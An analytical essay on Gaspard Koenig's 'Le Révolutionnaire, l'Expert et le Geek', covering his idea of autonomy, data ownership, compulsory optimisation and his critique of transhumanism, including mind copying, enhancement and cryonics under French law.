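# Gaspard Koenig's "Le Révolutionnaire, l'Expert et le Geek" and the critique of transhumanism

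## The book, its three figures and its idea of autonomy

*Le Révolutionnaire, l'Expert et le Geek. Combat pour l'autonomie* ("The Revolutionary, the Expert and the Geek: The Fight for Autonomy") is a work of political philosophy by the French writer Gaspard Koenig. He examines what individual freedom needs and what endangers it, and uses the third figure, the geek, to extend the question to a society that runs on personal data. Plon published the book in Paris in 2015, though some later references give 2016, including a hostile essay by the political scientist J.-M. del Percio on the website Initiative communiste.

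Koenig, born in 1982, is a philosopher by training. According to BingeBooks' author profile *Gaspard Koenig*, he entered the École normale supérieure in 2002, studied at Columbia University and passed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for teachers, in 2004. He then wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde, France's finance minister, and worked in London for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a think tank that calls itself classical liberal. "Liberal" here has its French sense of someone who defends the individual against political power, economic privilege and religious authority. Koenig has also taught philosophy at Sciences Po in Paris, and he stresses that he is not an economist. His think tank starts from a doctrine and recruits specialists to turn it into policy.

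### What Koenig means by autonomy

In *Gaspard Koenig – Génération Libre*, an interview of October 2016, Koenig said that the state's only purpose is to secure the individual's autonomy. Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide for themselves how to live. Koenig concludes that if each person is to decide, politics has no business fixing values for everyone. He applies this even to the work ethic, which some other liberals take for granted.

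Autonomy in this sense requires more than the absence of interference. A cleaner who can legally leave a bad job, but cannot pay next month's rent without it, is free in the sense that nobody is interfering with her. On Koenig's view she is still not fully autonomous, partly because she lacks money. He conceded in 2016 that real choice requires education and sufficient means, though he set the point aside as "another question entirely". The threat to autonomy can also come from outside the state. In *Gaspard Koenig : quel avenir pour le libéralisme après la crise ?*, Nicolas Clément's (2020) interview with him for the magazine *Valeurs actuelles*, Koenig said that the private sector often exercises the worst oppression of all.

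By 2020 Koenig also thought liberty should mean power over oneself, as he told Clément, borrowing the phrase from the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne. He thought equating freedom with ever more options was probably our greatest weakness. It would be rash to read this definition into a book published five years earlier, but it is compatible with the book's idea of autonomy, since a person can have a thousand options and still not run her own life.

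Autonomy also gives Koenig an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. He would protect free choice even when it reduces that total, which a utilitarian would not. Transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak cognition, is a further test of this idea of autonomy, because people who may decide how to live may also want to decide what to do with their bodies.

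### The revolutionary, the expert and the geek

Of the three figures in the title, the expert and the geek are threats, and the revolutionary is most likely an ally. The title can easily be read as a list of three threats.

The best evidence is a phrase from the book, which the 2016 interview quotes in a note. Koenig calls for a "centralisation puissante" (a powerful centralisation) to free the individual from his *tutelles*. The word means legal guardianship, such as a court sets up for a child, and Koenig extends it to the groups and authorities that decide on an adult's behalf. Del Percio adds that Koenig claims the label "liberal Jacobinism", and puts a scornful *sic* after the noun.

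The Jacobins were the revolutionary club whose leaders dominated France in 1793 and 1794, and their name now stands for central rule over equal citizens. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review describes how such rule could pass for liberation. Citizenship was to be a common denominator that dissolved every competing loyalty, and by subordinating individuals to it, the state would free them from whatever stood between them and the civic good. A standard example is the Le Chapelier law of 14 June 1791, which penalised trade corporations of every kind. It freed craftsmen from their guilds but also stopped them from combining with their fellow workers. How far the Revolution cleared away such groups is open to dispute. Anne Fretel (2006) argues in *Révolution française et association* that it regenerated associations more than it negated them.

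Pairing "liberal" with "Jacobin" is less odd than del Percio's *sic* suggests. The historian Jacques Guilhaumou, in *Jacobinisme et marxisme*, divides Jacobinism into three varieties of political liberalism, from moderate to radical. Koenig told Clément in 2020 that the state has a primary role in emancipating people, and he praised the revolutionaries of 1789 for inventing the modern state.

The evidence that Koenig sees the revolutionary as an ally is indirect. It consists of a phrase from the book, a label that a hostile reader reports and a remark Koenig made five years later, and it leaves open whether he approves of the Terror as well as of 1789. This is still a much better reading than the alternative, in which Koenig attacks the centralisation he asks for. The Jacobin tradition is nonetheless dangerous. As the Virginia Quarterly Review essay points out, the formula that promised to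 liberate the individual was eventually used to justify state control over him.

The expert would run society on the basis of superior knowledge. Koenig's historical example is Vichy, the regime that governed France under German occupation from 1940 to 1944. *Planisme*, the belief that competent managers should direct the economy according to a plan, had won followers on the left and the right in the 1930s, and Vichy gave some of them government posts. According to del Percio, the book likens socialist planning to Vichy's *planisme*. Del Percio is indignant about the comparison and does not explain the reasoning behind it. Presumably the similarity is that in both, people who claim to know better decide in advance what everyone else's work and resources are for.

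If the argument rests only on the origins of planning, it is weak, because French planning also has more honourable origins. The National Council of the Resistance, which coordinated the movements hostile to Vichy, had an economic programme that Koenig himself associates with an administered economy and national companies. Del Percio replies by crediting the Soviet plan with sparing the USSR the slump that followed 1929, with rapid industrialisation and with the victory over fascism. These collective results do not answer Koenig's complaint that a plan leaves people no say in their own lives.

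Koenig finds experts among liberals too. In 2020 he traced their rule to the Lippmann colloquium of 1938, a meeting in Paris where liberal thinkers tried to renew their doctrine. He told Clément that the colloquium gave the state a role again but opened the way to a utilitarian management of society that later contributed to neoliberalism. The geek seems to be the expert's successor. Koenig uses him to represent those who want to improve human life through digital technology and data, and whose optimisation of society could deprive people of their autonomy.

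### A strong state that stays far away

On its website, GenerationLibre looked forward to a world in which individual autonomy and spontaneous cooperation would replace centralised structures, but its founder, Koenig, called for powerful centralisation in his book. The 2016 interviewer put both statements to him and asked him to clarify.

Koenig wants a centralised and "very distant" state that guarantees a few mechanisms, and he would decentralise everything else. The guarantees include the rule of law, competition, police and diplomacy. He would place them at European level, where he thought most of the machinery already existed. His example of decentralisation was the free school, where a community designs the curriculum and hires the teachers, while the state pays for the school and evaluates it.

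This removes the flat contradiction, because a state can be strong in a few functions and absent from the rest. Koenig keeps the Jacobins' direct tie between the citizen and the central state but drops their unitary nation. The constitution of 1793, which the Jacobins' allies in the Convention drew up, declared the Republic "one and indivisible", and the present constitution, of 1958, still calls it indivisible. In the same interview, Koenig called that idea too rigid to last for ever and said he expected more secessions.

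The free school raises a harder problem, because the community that runs it may itself be the *tutelle*, for instance a sect that teaches its daughters to obey. A very distant state will not notice. A state that evaluates schools closely enough to notice has to decide what a good education is, and so must hold a collective value of the kind Koenig would keep out of politics. He saw at least part of this difficulty, remarking that secession is pleasant when London asks for independence and less so when a religious group wants to impose its own law. In picturing people who layer several identities, some local and some online, he assumes that they can leave any one of them.

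Since then Koenig has moved further towards local power. In 2020 he wanted radical decentralisation, including of taxes and regulation, to reduce the power of offices in Paris. Koenig (2026), *Nature et liberté en 2050*, is based on a talk he gave in November 2024. In that talk he still rejected planning, this time as an answer to ecological collapse. According to the foreword, he favoured a far more decentralised democracy, organised around "bioregions" more than states.

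### Basic income and the charge of dismantling social protection

Del Percio, writing around mid-2017, thinks Koenig uses the language of emancipation to disguise an attack on public health, state education and social insurance, the security that the labour movement won through long struggle. He argues that these are Koenig's real target when he attacks the authorities that hold individuals back, and that removing them in the name of autonomy would leave people exposed to the market. He places Koenig in a line of French thinkers and employers who, from the 1990s, began to present risk as something everyone should carry, whereas it had previously been the owner's justification for profit.

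Koenig's basic income is the obvious test of this charge. A basic income is an equal sum that the state pays to every citizen, with nothing asked in return. GenerationLibre's version, the LIBER, is funded by a tax on income. In the 2016 interview Koenig said that it leaves health care, pensions, unemployment insurance, disability benefits and housing support unchanged. It replaces the minimum-income allowance and similar payments, and it absorbs child benefit, so that the state pays each person directly instead of through the family. This is liberal Jacobinism on a small scale, because the central state bypasses an intermediate group to deal with the individual. By 2020 the scheme had become a "citizens' floor", a universal tax credit that he combined with a proportional tax from the first euro earned. He told Clément that the tax cancels out the credit above roughly 2,000 euros of income.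 He claimed that the scheme would cost the state nothing extra.

Del Percio is wrong about these proposals as written. A plan that keeps health care and pensions does not dismantle social protection, and an unconditional income would give the cleaner a power she never had to refuse her bad job. Koenig made that argument himself when his interviewer objected that employers would cut wages by the amount of the payment. He admitted that this could happen to low-skilled workers, but said they would be in a stronger bargaining position because nobody would need to work to survive.

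How much a basic income strengthens the worker's position depends on the amount, and here the objection is partly right. A basic income too low to live on leaves her where she was, and Koenig opposes the minimum wage that might otherwise protect her. He also said in 2020 that his aim was less to reduce inequality than to end extreme poverty, and that solidarity is essentially a private choice. No design of basic income will settle his disagreement with del Percio about what the welfare state is for. Del Percio sees social protection as a collective achievement that workers hold by right, while Koenig sees it as a means to individual freedom. A government that shares Koenig's view could cut whatever it judged unnecessary for that freedom.

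Part of del Percio's description of Koenig is out of date. He links Koenig to the Chicago school of free-market economists because Koenig wanted to connect it with French postmodern philosophy. By 2020, Koenig wanted to break definitively with the doctrine of Milton Friedman, the school's best-known figure, and complained that neoliberals had confused free markets with the worship of conglomerates.

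### The individual as nomad

The postmodern end of that bridge was Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995), the French philosopher of desire and of flows that escape every fixed order. In 2013 Koenig published a book of lessons on him, whose subtitle describes Deleuze's philosophy as a Kantian system with an anarcho-capitalist politics, meaning markets without a state. According to del Percio's account of the book, Deleuze sees capitalism as the final release of flows, with wealth so mobile that no state apparatus can catch up with it. Koenig asked what could be more "rhizomatic" than financial markets. The rhizome, a root that spreads sideways with no trunk or centre, is Deleuze's image for a network without hierarchy, which fits poorly with a call for powerful centralisation.

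*Le Révolutionnaire, l'Expert et le Geek* nevertheless closes on a Deleuzian image, the individual as a nomad. The 2016 interviewer described this nomad as a little caught up in the flow of the world, and found him hard to reconcile with the person Koenig hopes to see, who has thrown off every guardian and overcome the law. He asked whether that person was not closer to Nietzsche's superman. A liberal judges everything else from the fixed point of the individual, but for Deleuze, as Koenig explained in reply, the individual is only the product of much deeper currents. If so, it is unclear whose autonomy the state is supposed to secure.

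In reply, Koenig wondered whether to push autonomy beyond the individual, and said that he feels the same fascination and repulsion each time he reads Deleuze. "I still don't quite know what to think of the individual," he admitted. For the time being he was working to make the individual autonomous, which he thought "should already be good enough".

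## How optimisation by data could reduce freedom

Koenig objects to the geek because of optimisation, the use of data to steer people's choices towards the best total result for a group. He argues that digital services optimise for the group, which may not give a particular user the best result. Anyone who opts out makes the result a little worse for everyone else, so social pressure and eventually the law push people to comply. A person who cannot depart from the optimum no longer decides how to live, and so is not autonomous. This conclusion comes from the 2016 interviewer's summary of the book, and the steps leading to it come from what Koenig said and wrote between 2016 and 2023.

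### The ladder and the road

Koenig gave his clearest illustration in an interview with Napreenko (2023), in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*. Five people stand on rung 5 of a ladder. Four move up to rung 7 and one drops to rung 3, so the average rises from 5 to 6.2. Anyone who looks only at the average must approve, and would have to approve even if the fifth person fell off the ladder, since the average would still rise to 5.6.

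He applied the same logic to satellite navigation, where the suggested route may improve traffic overall without being the best one for the driver who receives it. In an invented example, a hundred commuters can take either a back road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a main road, which takes one minute for every five cars on it. If each driver looks for the faster road, they all end up on the main road and take 20 minutes. An app that sends half of them each way cuts the average to 15 minutes, because the main road then takes only 10. But a driver assigned to the back road who takes the main road instead gets to work in 10.2 minutes. She saves 9.8 minutes, while the fifty drivers already on the main road lose 12 seconds each, or ten minutes in all.

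So opting out leaves other people worse off, as Koenig claims. The example also explains why compulsion is tempting, since every driver on the back road has a reason to disobey. But it is milder than the ladder example, because nobody's journey is longer than it was before the app, whereas the person on rung 3 has lost something.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that digital services seek the best result for the group. A company whose users can switch to a rival has little reason to send them on a slower route to help other drivers, and Koenig gave Napreenko no evidence that navigation apps do so. Much of what he complains about is optimisation for the seller rather than for the greatest total happiness. He said his new projector would show films only through Netflix, Google Play and YouTube. *My data are mine* (Léger, Landreau and colleagues, 2018), a report for Koenig's think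 tank, describes free email services that scan private messages so that advertisers can turn more readers into buyers.

Steering people for the benefit of the group is more likely where a public authority has an interest in traffic, energy or health, and Koenig expects compulsion in these areas. In the introduction he wrote for Léger and colleagues, he predicted that governments would be tempted to require smart meters to save electricity, linked GPS systems to prevent jams and accidents, and connected bracelets to improve public health. A small part of this has happened. Since March 2018 the European Union has required new car models to carry eCall, which sends the car's position to the emergency services after a serious crash but does not oblige drivers to follow a recommended route.

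Koenig's argument holds only if there are many compulsory optima, covering so much of life that people have little left to decide. This is presumably what he meant in 2016 by a society of "obligatory optimisation". A single compulsory optimum does not destroy autonomy, since people who must all drive on the same side of the road still run their own lives.

### Google's objection

The 2016 interviewer had already put the book's warning to Google's director of economics, who dismissed it. He said that even if Google's recommendations always found exactly the book a reader was looking for, she could still ask for books outside her usual interests. Koenig conceded that this might be true and turned to other examples. He asked whether he would be free to choose a self-driving car without GPS, and thought he probably would not, because that choice would make things worse for the rest of society.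 He also asked whether he could refuse to give his health data.

This does change the subject, because a reader can ignore a recommendation but a driver has to obey a ban on cars without GPS. Koenig showed that the economist had picked an easy case, but he also conceded that case, and with it a good part of the book's warning about ever better customised services.

Koenig could have given a better reply, which is that people cannot decline an influence they do not know about. A reader must notice that her choices have narrowed before she can ask for something outside her usual interests. In his 2018 introduction, Koenig recalls an experiment in which Facebook altered the posts that 700,000 users saw to manipulate their emotions, relying on terms of use that permitted "research and analysis". Koenig's own habits, however, rather support Google's position. He told Napreenko that he has turned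 off all notifications and memorises a route before he sets out, and that people can avoid personalised results by making their searches anonymous. These options are available at least to people with the time and knowledge to use them. A group of hackers in Berlin had gone further and would not meet him if he carried a smartphone.

### Bentham, Mill and the right to err

Koenig blames compulsory optimisation on the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), which seeks the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Bentham also designed the panopticon, a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every cell. Koenig connects the two because a planner who wants the best total result needs to see what everyone is doing, and large-scale data now makes this possible. He invokes John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) against Bentham to defend a "right to err", the freedom to make a choice that is worse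 for oneself or for the group. He accepts the drawbacks, saying in 2016 that society may find fewer vaccines and traffic may flow less smoothly if people are allowed to keep their data to themselves.

Mill is an awkward ally for Koenig because he was a utilitarian too. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended freedom largely for its long-run benefits. People who try different ways of living discover which ones are good, and a society that forces everyone into today's best practice stops learning. Koenig could use this argument more than he does. If every driver has followed the same instructions for ten years, nobody has fresh evidence about the other roads, and the recommended route may no longer be the best.

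The harder test is Mill's harm principle, by which society may restrain an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. This protects mistakes that harm only the person who makes them, and Koenig applies it consistently. In *Données personnelles* (Bellanger and Koenig, 2018), a debate on data ownership, Koenig told an audience member from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that he flatly opposed the court's view that the state must protect individuals against themselves. He traced that view to a 1975 decision on helmets and seat belts.

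Errors that harm the group are different. Mill thought the state could compel some acts that benefit others, such as giving evidence in court. He also thought people could do harm by failing to act, although he wanted more caution about compulsion in those cases. A patient who withholds records that would help researchers find a vaccine is not so different from a witness who does not want to testify. Koenig weakened his position in 2016 by saying that someone who uses a service without sharing data is "causing harm to the community". If this is harm, Mill's principle allows society to consider restraint.

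Koenig would do better to deny that it is harm in Mill's sense. Mill distinguished damage to identifiable people from a diffuse inconvenience that society can bear for the sake of freedom. Adding twelve seconds to fifty people's journeys is surely an inconvenience, as is, in most cases, leaving one record out of a medical study. But a self-driving car that hides its position from the cars around it could kill another driver. The right to err therefore holds for slower traffic and most medical research, but not for some versions of the self-driving car example that Koenig used against Google.

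### A price for refusing

Koenig's practical remedy is to give individuals a legal property right in their personal data. He argues that companies already enjoy intellectual property in the databases they build, while the people whose data fill those databases own nothing. In the press release for GenerationLibre's report *Mes data sont à moi* (2018), he said people should be able either to keep their data and pay for access to a platform, or to sell the data to Facebook at a market price.

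Each person could set different terms for different data. Someone might give health records to researchers for free, sell their shopping history and pay to keep their location private. Koenig said he would happily pay the navigation app Waze for that privacy, while a lorry driver, whose location is worth far more to the company, could ask to be paid for sharing it. Specialised firms would negotiate on people's behalf. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, would handle a stream of "nano-payments" worth fractions of a cent.

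The payment for withholding data connects the scheme to the right to err, because a person who refuses to share can stay free by paying for the cost this imposes on the group. In *Kœnig-Solly* (Durand-Parenti, Grallet and Parrino, 2018), Laurent Solly, Facebook's director for France, said that using Facebook without providing personal data would make no sense, because sharing information is the point of it. Sharing is the point of posting a photograph for friends, but not of the profile that the company builds for advertisers.

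Koenig took most of the mechanism from *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Le Texier explains in *Misère de l'humanité numérique ?* that Lanier wanted to trace every piece of online content to its author and make platforms pay users for the information they collect. Lanier was mainly worried that the digital economy was destroying middle-class livelihoods, whereas Koenig cares more about control. Lanier also co-signed a paper that asked whether data should count as labour. GenerationLibre treats it as capital because, it argues, data flows without effort from people who own themselves. Koenig admitted in 2016 that this leads to ownership of the body.

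Le Texier doubts that users would profit from Lanier's system, because most people consume more online than they produce. They would earn little and spend more, while the big platforms took a cut of every transaction. For *Monetisation of personal data* (2025), the French data protection authority (CNIL) surveyed 2,082 French residents, of whom 65% said they would sell their data and 35% said they would not at any price. The CNIL combined the answers with an estimate of what companies would pay to calculate a price of about 40 euros a month for each service, though it expects the real figure to be lower.

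That is more than Le Texier's objection would suggest, but it makes refusal expensive. If a platform may charge a user what her data would have earned, she owes about 40 euros a month for keeping it private. In CNIL's *Are we ready to pay for online services without targeted advertising?* (2025), only 25% of people would pay for a social network without targeted advertising, and 72% of those would pay less than 5 euros. Very few would therefore pay 40 euros for their privacy, which is the price others want for giving up theirs.

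### The objections of French and European regulators

The CNIL opposed the idea from the start. Revue Banque listed its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, among the opponents, along with Mounir Mahjoubi, a member of the government. By Koenig's account, she told him at once that people would end up selling their kidneys. The CNIL now makes a more technical objection, that under current law people cannot transfer ownership of their data because they cannot waive the right to consult it or to object to its use. They can at most grant a right to use it.

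Koenig had largely accepted this by 2018. He proposed a base of rights that no one could sell, with a market on top, and cited Mill's view that a person cannot sell himself into slavery. The power to consent cannot be sold either. This was a real retreat from his position two years earlier, when he had imagined a customer handing over all his data "for ever". His opponent in the debate, Pierre Bellanger, founder of the radio station Skyrock, pointed out that what remains is closer to a licence than a sale. European law requires consent for specific purposes, so every resale for a new purpose would need new consent. People would click "OK" and move on, as they already do. Koenig himself had complained that the average American would need 76 days to read the terms they accept in a year, and his remedy could easily add to that reading. The think tank GenerationLibre developed two models in *Aux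 data, citoyens !* (2019), one based on contracts and the other on property.

Large platforms have introduced a version of Koenig's choice without any property right, by asking users either to accept targeted advertising or to pay. European regulators concluded in the EDPB's *Avis 08/2024 sur la validité du consentement* (2024) that offering only these two options does not produce valid consent in most cases. The think tank Génération Libre continued to defend data ownership in *Fuite de données* (2026), arguing that it would give companies a financial reason to protect data against leaks.

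Owning personal data is a modest defence against the state. Koenig accepts that public authorities could expropriate data for a tax or health database, within legal limits and with a right of appeal. When the Conseil d'État warned that ownership would create difficulties for public authorities, he welcomed this because agencies would have to justify collecting data, if necessary before a judge. That would slow obligatory optimisation, but a government with a good enough reason could still impose it.

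### Data about other people

Bellanger defended something close to data ownership in a 2014 book but later changed his mind, because data about one person nearly always reveals something about others. He compared personal data to a ball of wool that unravels when someone pulls one end, rather than the bag of marbles people imagine. An address book, for example, contains other people's details. In his more troubling example, volunteers in a medical study hand over their supermarket receipts. If the researchers find that certain shopping habits are associated with colon cancer, an insurer can charge more to a shopper with those habits who never took part.

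Koenig put his trust in technology. Facial recognition might one day let each person in a group photograph decide whether to be identifiable, and smart contracts could divide the value. This may work when several people appear in the same record, but it does not help the shopper, who appears in none of the study's records and has no contract to refuse.

He also said he could not see how his location data would reveal anything about anyone but himself. That is hard to reconcile with his own scheme. Waze is useful because it can use one driver's slow progress to warn the next of a jam. If Koenig's location revealed nothing beyond his own movements, withholding it would not harm other drivers, and he would have no loss to pay for.

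Inference from other people's data weakens the remedy of letting individuals sell or withhold their own. A company that can infer a woman's habits from neighbours who sold their data has little need to buy hers, and her refusal to sell does not protect her. The information that moves one person down to rung 3 of Koenig's ladder may come entirely from the other four. Bellanger would instead treat data as a common good in which individuals keep certain rights. Koenig replied that the state might then control everything without safeguards. That is a fair worry, but it does not solve the woman's problem.

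### Those who need the money

Koenig concedes that people would trade their privacy. He said that after he presented the idea on a popular television programme, many viewers wrote to the think tank to ask where they could collect the money. Receiving 40 euros from each of several services would matter to a cleaner who cannot pay next month's rent, so she would sell privacy that a richer neighbour would keep.

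Koenig's answer is a basic income, which would let the cleaner refuse to sell her data. The two proposals fit together, but the poor are then protected only if the basic income is also adopted and is high enough to live on. In 2016 he also suggested that people could top up their basic income by selling data, which gives her a reason to sell. He is impatient with the idea that the poor need protection from bad decisions, and cites basic income experiments in India in which recipients paid off debts, repaired their roofs and sent their children to school. But the cleaner's decision to sell may be sensible, and her problem is that she cannot afford to refuse.

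Julien Aubert, a member of parliament in the audience, added that a lorry driver has little bargaining power against Google, and might learn years later that his data had helped to build the AI that replaced him. Koenig's best response was the data cooperative, such as myCO, to which he belonged, whose members pool their data, share the dividends equally and have one vote each. A cooperative could get the driver a better price, and perhaps a say in what the buyer does with the data, but a driver who needs the money will still have to sell.

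## What Koenig rejects in transhumanism and what self-ownership permits

Koenig's case for data ownership leads to self-ownership, the principle that each person owns their body and may do as they wish with it. He admitted this in the 2016 interview *Gaspard Koenig*, adding that it "paves the way for many implications in regards to transhumanism". When the interviewer asked what question he had missed, Koenig replied that they should have talked more about transhumanism. He dislikes much of what transhumanists hope for, but under his principles he must permit most of it.

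### Four transhumanist aims

Transhumanists pursue at least four aims: living longer, improving healthy bodies and minds, copying a mind into a computer, and reaching a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours. A person can hold some of these aims and reject others. Someone who takes a drug to slow ageing, for example, may think that copying a mind is nonsense.

Koenig stated his principle most clearly in April 2015, the year the book came out, in his preface to *Libre disposition de soi* (2015), a note by the jurist Daniel Borrillo that Koenig's think tank published. Borrillo argues for a right to dispose freely of one's own body, provided that the person's consent is valid and the choice does not harm anyone else. In the preface, Koenig names euthanasia, prostitution, surrogacy "or soon transhumanism" as disputes about that right, and proposes writing it into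 the French Constitution.

A treatment that slowed ageing in a consenting adult would pass both tests. Koenig names no treatment, so this is an inference, but a safe one. He himself is inclined to accept death. In his talk of November 2024, he said that an unbeliever can take comfort in the thought that the body's particles go on to feed other life. But his 2015 preface separates law, which governs relations between autonomous individuals, from the morality that holds groups together, so he can welcome mortality for himself without wanting the state to impose it on others.

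The same rule covers enhancement when an adult wants a better memory or stronger legs, but not when parents want to edit an embryo, since the child has not chosen anything. Koenig came close to this question in 2023, when he told Napreenko that society had discussed human cloning and rejected it. He appealed to a broad consensus and to the values a society chooses, although in 2016 he had said that an open society has no collectively defined values. If consensus is enough to ban cloning, it is also enough to ban memory implants, and the constitutional right he proposed in 2015 would exist to stop majorities from doing that. He could have argued instead that a clone is another person, who never consented.

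The singularity is different because nobody can choose it for herself alone. Self-ownership may entitle a person to alter her own brain, but not to build a machine that will run other people's lives. A superintelligence that worked out the best life for everyone would complete the geek's project of optimisation, so Koenig's idea of autonomy counts against it. This is also an inference, since Koenig regards superintelligence as an imaginary threat. Philosophie magazine explained the singularity to French readers in 2014, in a report from Silicon Valley on the Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded with some of the investor Peter Thiel's money.

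### Digital immortality and devices with souls

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil describes what copying a mind might involve. He says he keeps 50 boxes of his dead father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He hopes an AI will one day combine them with DNA from the grave and memories that tiny robots extract from his own brain to bring his father back.

Koenig rejects this kind of hope. He told Napreenko that people talk about digital immortality as if discrete, digitised data captured more than a tiny fraction of what living, continuous bodies can do. He is surely right about the 50 boxes. Bills and a doctoral thesis leave out nearly everything about a man, and his son's memories record how he seemed to someone else.

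Koenig's argument from the contrast between discrete and continuous is weaker than he thinks. A compact disc stores continuous sound as separate numbers, 44,100 a second for each channel, and loses almost nothing that a listener could hear. A detailed enough scan might do the same for a brain. Koenig makes a better argument elsewhere in the interview, that human thought is rooted in bodily processes such as homeostasis, by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry stable. A copy of the brain's wiring would leave those out. Rey (2020), in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, similarly complains that computer engineers have imposed their own ideas on living things. But an engineer could reply that she would simulate the body as well, and neither Koenig nor Rey shows that she must fail.

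An older objection is that if a machine could run a perfect copy of a man while he was still alive, there would be two of them, and the original would still die. This objection does not depend on how much data a computer can hold, and Koenig did not raise it with Napreenko.

Koenig treats digital immortality as part of a wider habit of giving objects souls, a kind of animism. He complained that Amazon asks children to say "please" to Alexa, its voice assistant, and he detests treating a technological object as anything other than what it is. He called the habit infantile and regressive, a retreat from the gains of the Enlightenment. The Alexa example is weak, since a parent may want a child to practise good manners without believing that the loudspeaker has feelings. His charge also concerns present devices, so it cannot settle whether a complete copy of a human mind would be a person, in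 which case it would be a mistake to treat it as a mere object.

Both objections apply to copying minds, and the one about animism also applies to people who speak of a coming machine intelligence as a deity. Neither applies to longer life or most enhancement, because the living body continues in both cases. If a person is a living, continuous body, that is even a reason to extend the body's life.

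They don't justify a ban either. Koenig thinks someone who pays to have himself copied into a computer is making a mistake, but he defends the right to make mistakes. A worry about autonomy would be harder to set aside, and he came close to raising one when he mocked the "cloud" metaphor. He said there is no data without energy, which is why he prints his photographs. A person who existed only as data would depend entirely on whoever paid for the electricity, and a company that could switch her off would have far more power over her than a guild ever had over a craftsman.

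### Who owns the body in French law

Since 1994, under the French Civil Code, no one can own the human body, its parts or its products. Lawyers call the person *indisponible*, or unavailable for trade. Koenig explained in 2016 that people therefore cannot sell themselves into slavery, sell their organs or freeze themselves for the future.

Borrillo traces the rule to Christianity. Pope Pius XII told a congress of doctors in 1954 that man has only the *usufruct* of his body, meaning the right to use it without owning it. Borrillo thinks "human dignity" is now the secular version of this idea and allows the state to protect people against themselves. He would redefine dignity as each person's right to act on their own beliefs, values or interests.

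For the opposite view, Koenig relies on the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704), who wrote that "every man has a property in his own person". In his debate with Bellanger, Koenig said that with this claim Locke had broken with the idea that we belong to God. But in the same treatise Locke calls human beings God's property and concludes that they have no right to destroy themselves. Koenig therefore has to find a basis for self-ownership that doesn't depend on Locke's theology.

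Koenig used the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctors developed a valuable cell line from his cells, to show the practical stakes. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore could seek damages for the way his doctors had treated him, but could not claim the cells as his property. Borrillo finds this paradoxical, because the court denied the patient a right to profit but allowed it to the companies. Koenig said that replacing "plasma" with "data" in the judges' opinions would produce today's arguments against data ownership.

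The comparison also shows why data ownership need not lead to ownership of the body. A patient can sell a copy of her medical record and still have the record, but she can't sell a kidney and keep it. Copyright already allows a novelist to sell something that comes from her without allowing her to sell an organ, and a legislature could do the same for data. Génération Libre's *Fuites de données en France* (2026) proposes a data property right in the Civil Code, where it could coexist with the existing ban on selling the body.

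Koenig conceded more in 2016 than his proposal required, probably because he wants the larger principle of self-ownership anyway. In his preface to the French edition of the think tank's data report, Génération Libre (2018), he called data ownership the prelude to true ownership of oneself. Later that year he instead used self-ownership as the premise, telling Bellanger that he may sell his data because he already owns himself.

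Koenig has been less definite about what else an owner may sell. When the head of the CNIL objected that people would end up selling their kidneys, he did not rule it out, answering that attitudes change and that Americans may already sell their plasma. In 2023 he told Napreenko that having a market economy does not mean we can buy or sell people. The two remarks are compatible if body parts may be sold but whole people may not. Borrillo lets the state intervene where there is fraud, coercion or a financial imbalance between the parties, which could well include the case of a cleaner who sells a kidney to pay her rent.

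### Paying to be frozen

Freezing is a simpler case than selling a kidney because the person sells nothing. A cryonics company cools a client's body after death, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in the hope that future doctors can repair and revive it. Nobody has yet revived a human being this way.

French law permits only burial and cremation. Borrillo objects that this excludes freezing even when it poses no danger to public health, and cites court rulings of 2002 and 2003 on the Martinot family. Raymond Martinot, a doctor, had frozen his wife's body in the cellar of their château in 1984, and when he died in 2002 his son froze him too. The authorities refused permission, and the Conseil d'État upheld the refusal in 2006. Soon after the ruling, the son found that the freezer had broken down and had both bodies cremated.

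Suppose a retired engineer with no dependants uses her savings to pay for a contract to have her body frozen. She is competent, under no pressure, and knows it will probably fail. Her choice passes both of Borrillo's tests, so Koenig seems bound to allow it. Because he defends the right to err, he can't object to the poor odds. The Martinots' freezer shows that she will depend on other people to keep her cold for decades, but that is a reason to regulate the company's finances and maintenance.

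French law lets people choose between burial and cremation, and their families are expected to comply. The engineer is asking for a third option. One might object that self-ownership ends at death and that a corpse has no autonomy to protect, but French law does not follow that principle consistently, since it already gives weight to people's wishes about their remains.

In *Composing with decomposing*, Koenig defends "humusation", the composting of human remains, as an alternative to burial and cremation because it connects the dead to the living world and might "help reconcile us with ourselves". The deputy Pierrick Courbon noted in *Pratiques funéraires*, a written question to the interior minister, that composting is illegal because French law allows only burial and cremation. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, Germany and fourteen American states allow composting, and 46%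 of French people in one poll would be willing to use it.

Composting and freezing express opposite attitudes to death, but both are choices about one's own remains. Koenig can hardly ask the law to respect his wish to become soil but refuse the engineer's wish to avoid it. He could point out that keeping her body frozen uses energy continuously. That might justify making her pay the full environmental cost, but it would hardly justify a ban, given how much energy people are allowed to use while they are alive.

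Her case becomes harder if she has a brain tumour and wants the company to freeze her before the tumour destroys her memory, because she would then be asking someone to end her life. Borrillo's note defends assisted suicide for people who freely ask for it, and Koenig's preface makes no exception for people who hope to be revived.

### When enhancement stops being a choice

Enhancement is less private than freezing, because one person's choice can change what others have to do. Suppose a hundred junior surgeons compete for ten posts, and a drug raises anyone's exam score by 15 points but ruins their sleep. If one candidate takes it, she may win a post she would otherwise have missed. If all hundred take it, the ranking stays the same and they all sleep badly. Each of them consented, but anyone who refused would have risked losing a post to those who took the drug.

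This differs from the optimisation Koenig attacks because the overall result is worse, so a utilitarian would object too. Koenig's own objection applies if the drug also makes operations safer. Patients then benefit, a surgeon who declines the drug lowers average safety, and the hospital has a respectable reason to insist that she take it. She is in the same position as the driver who wants a car without GPS.

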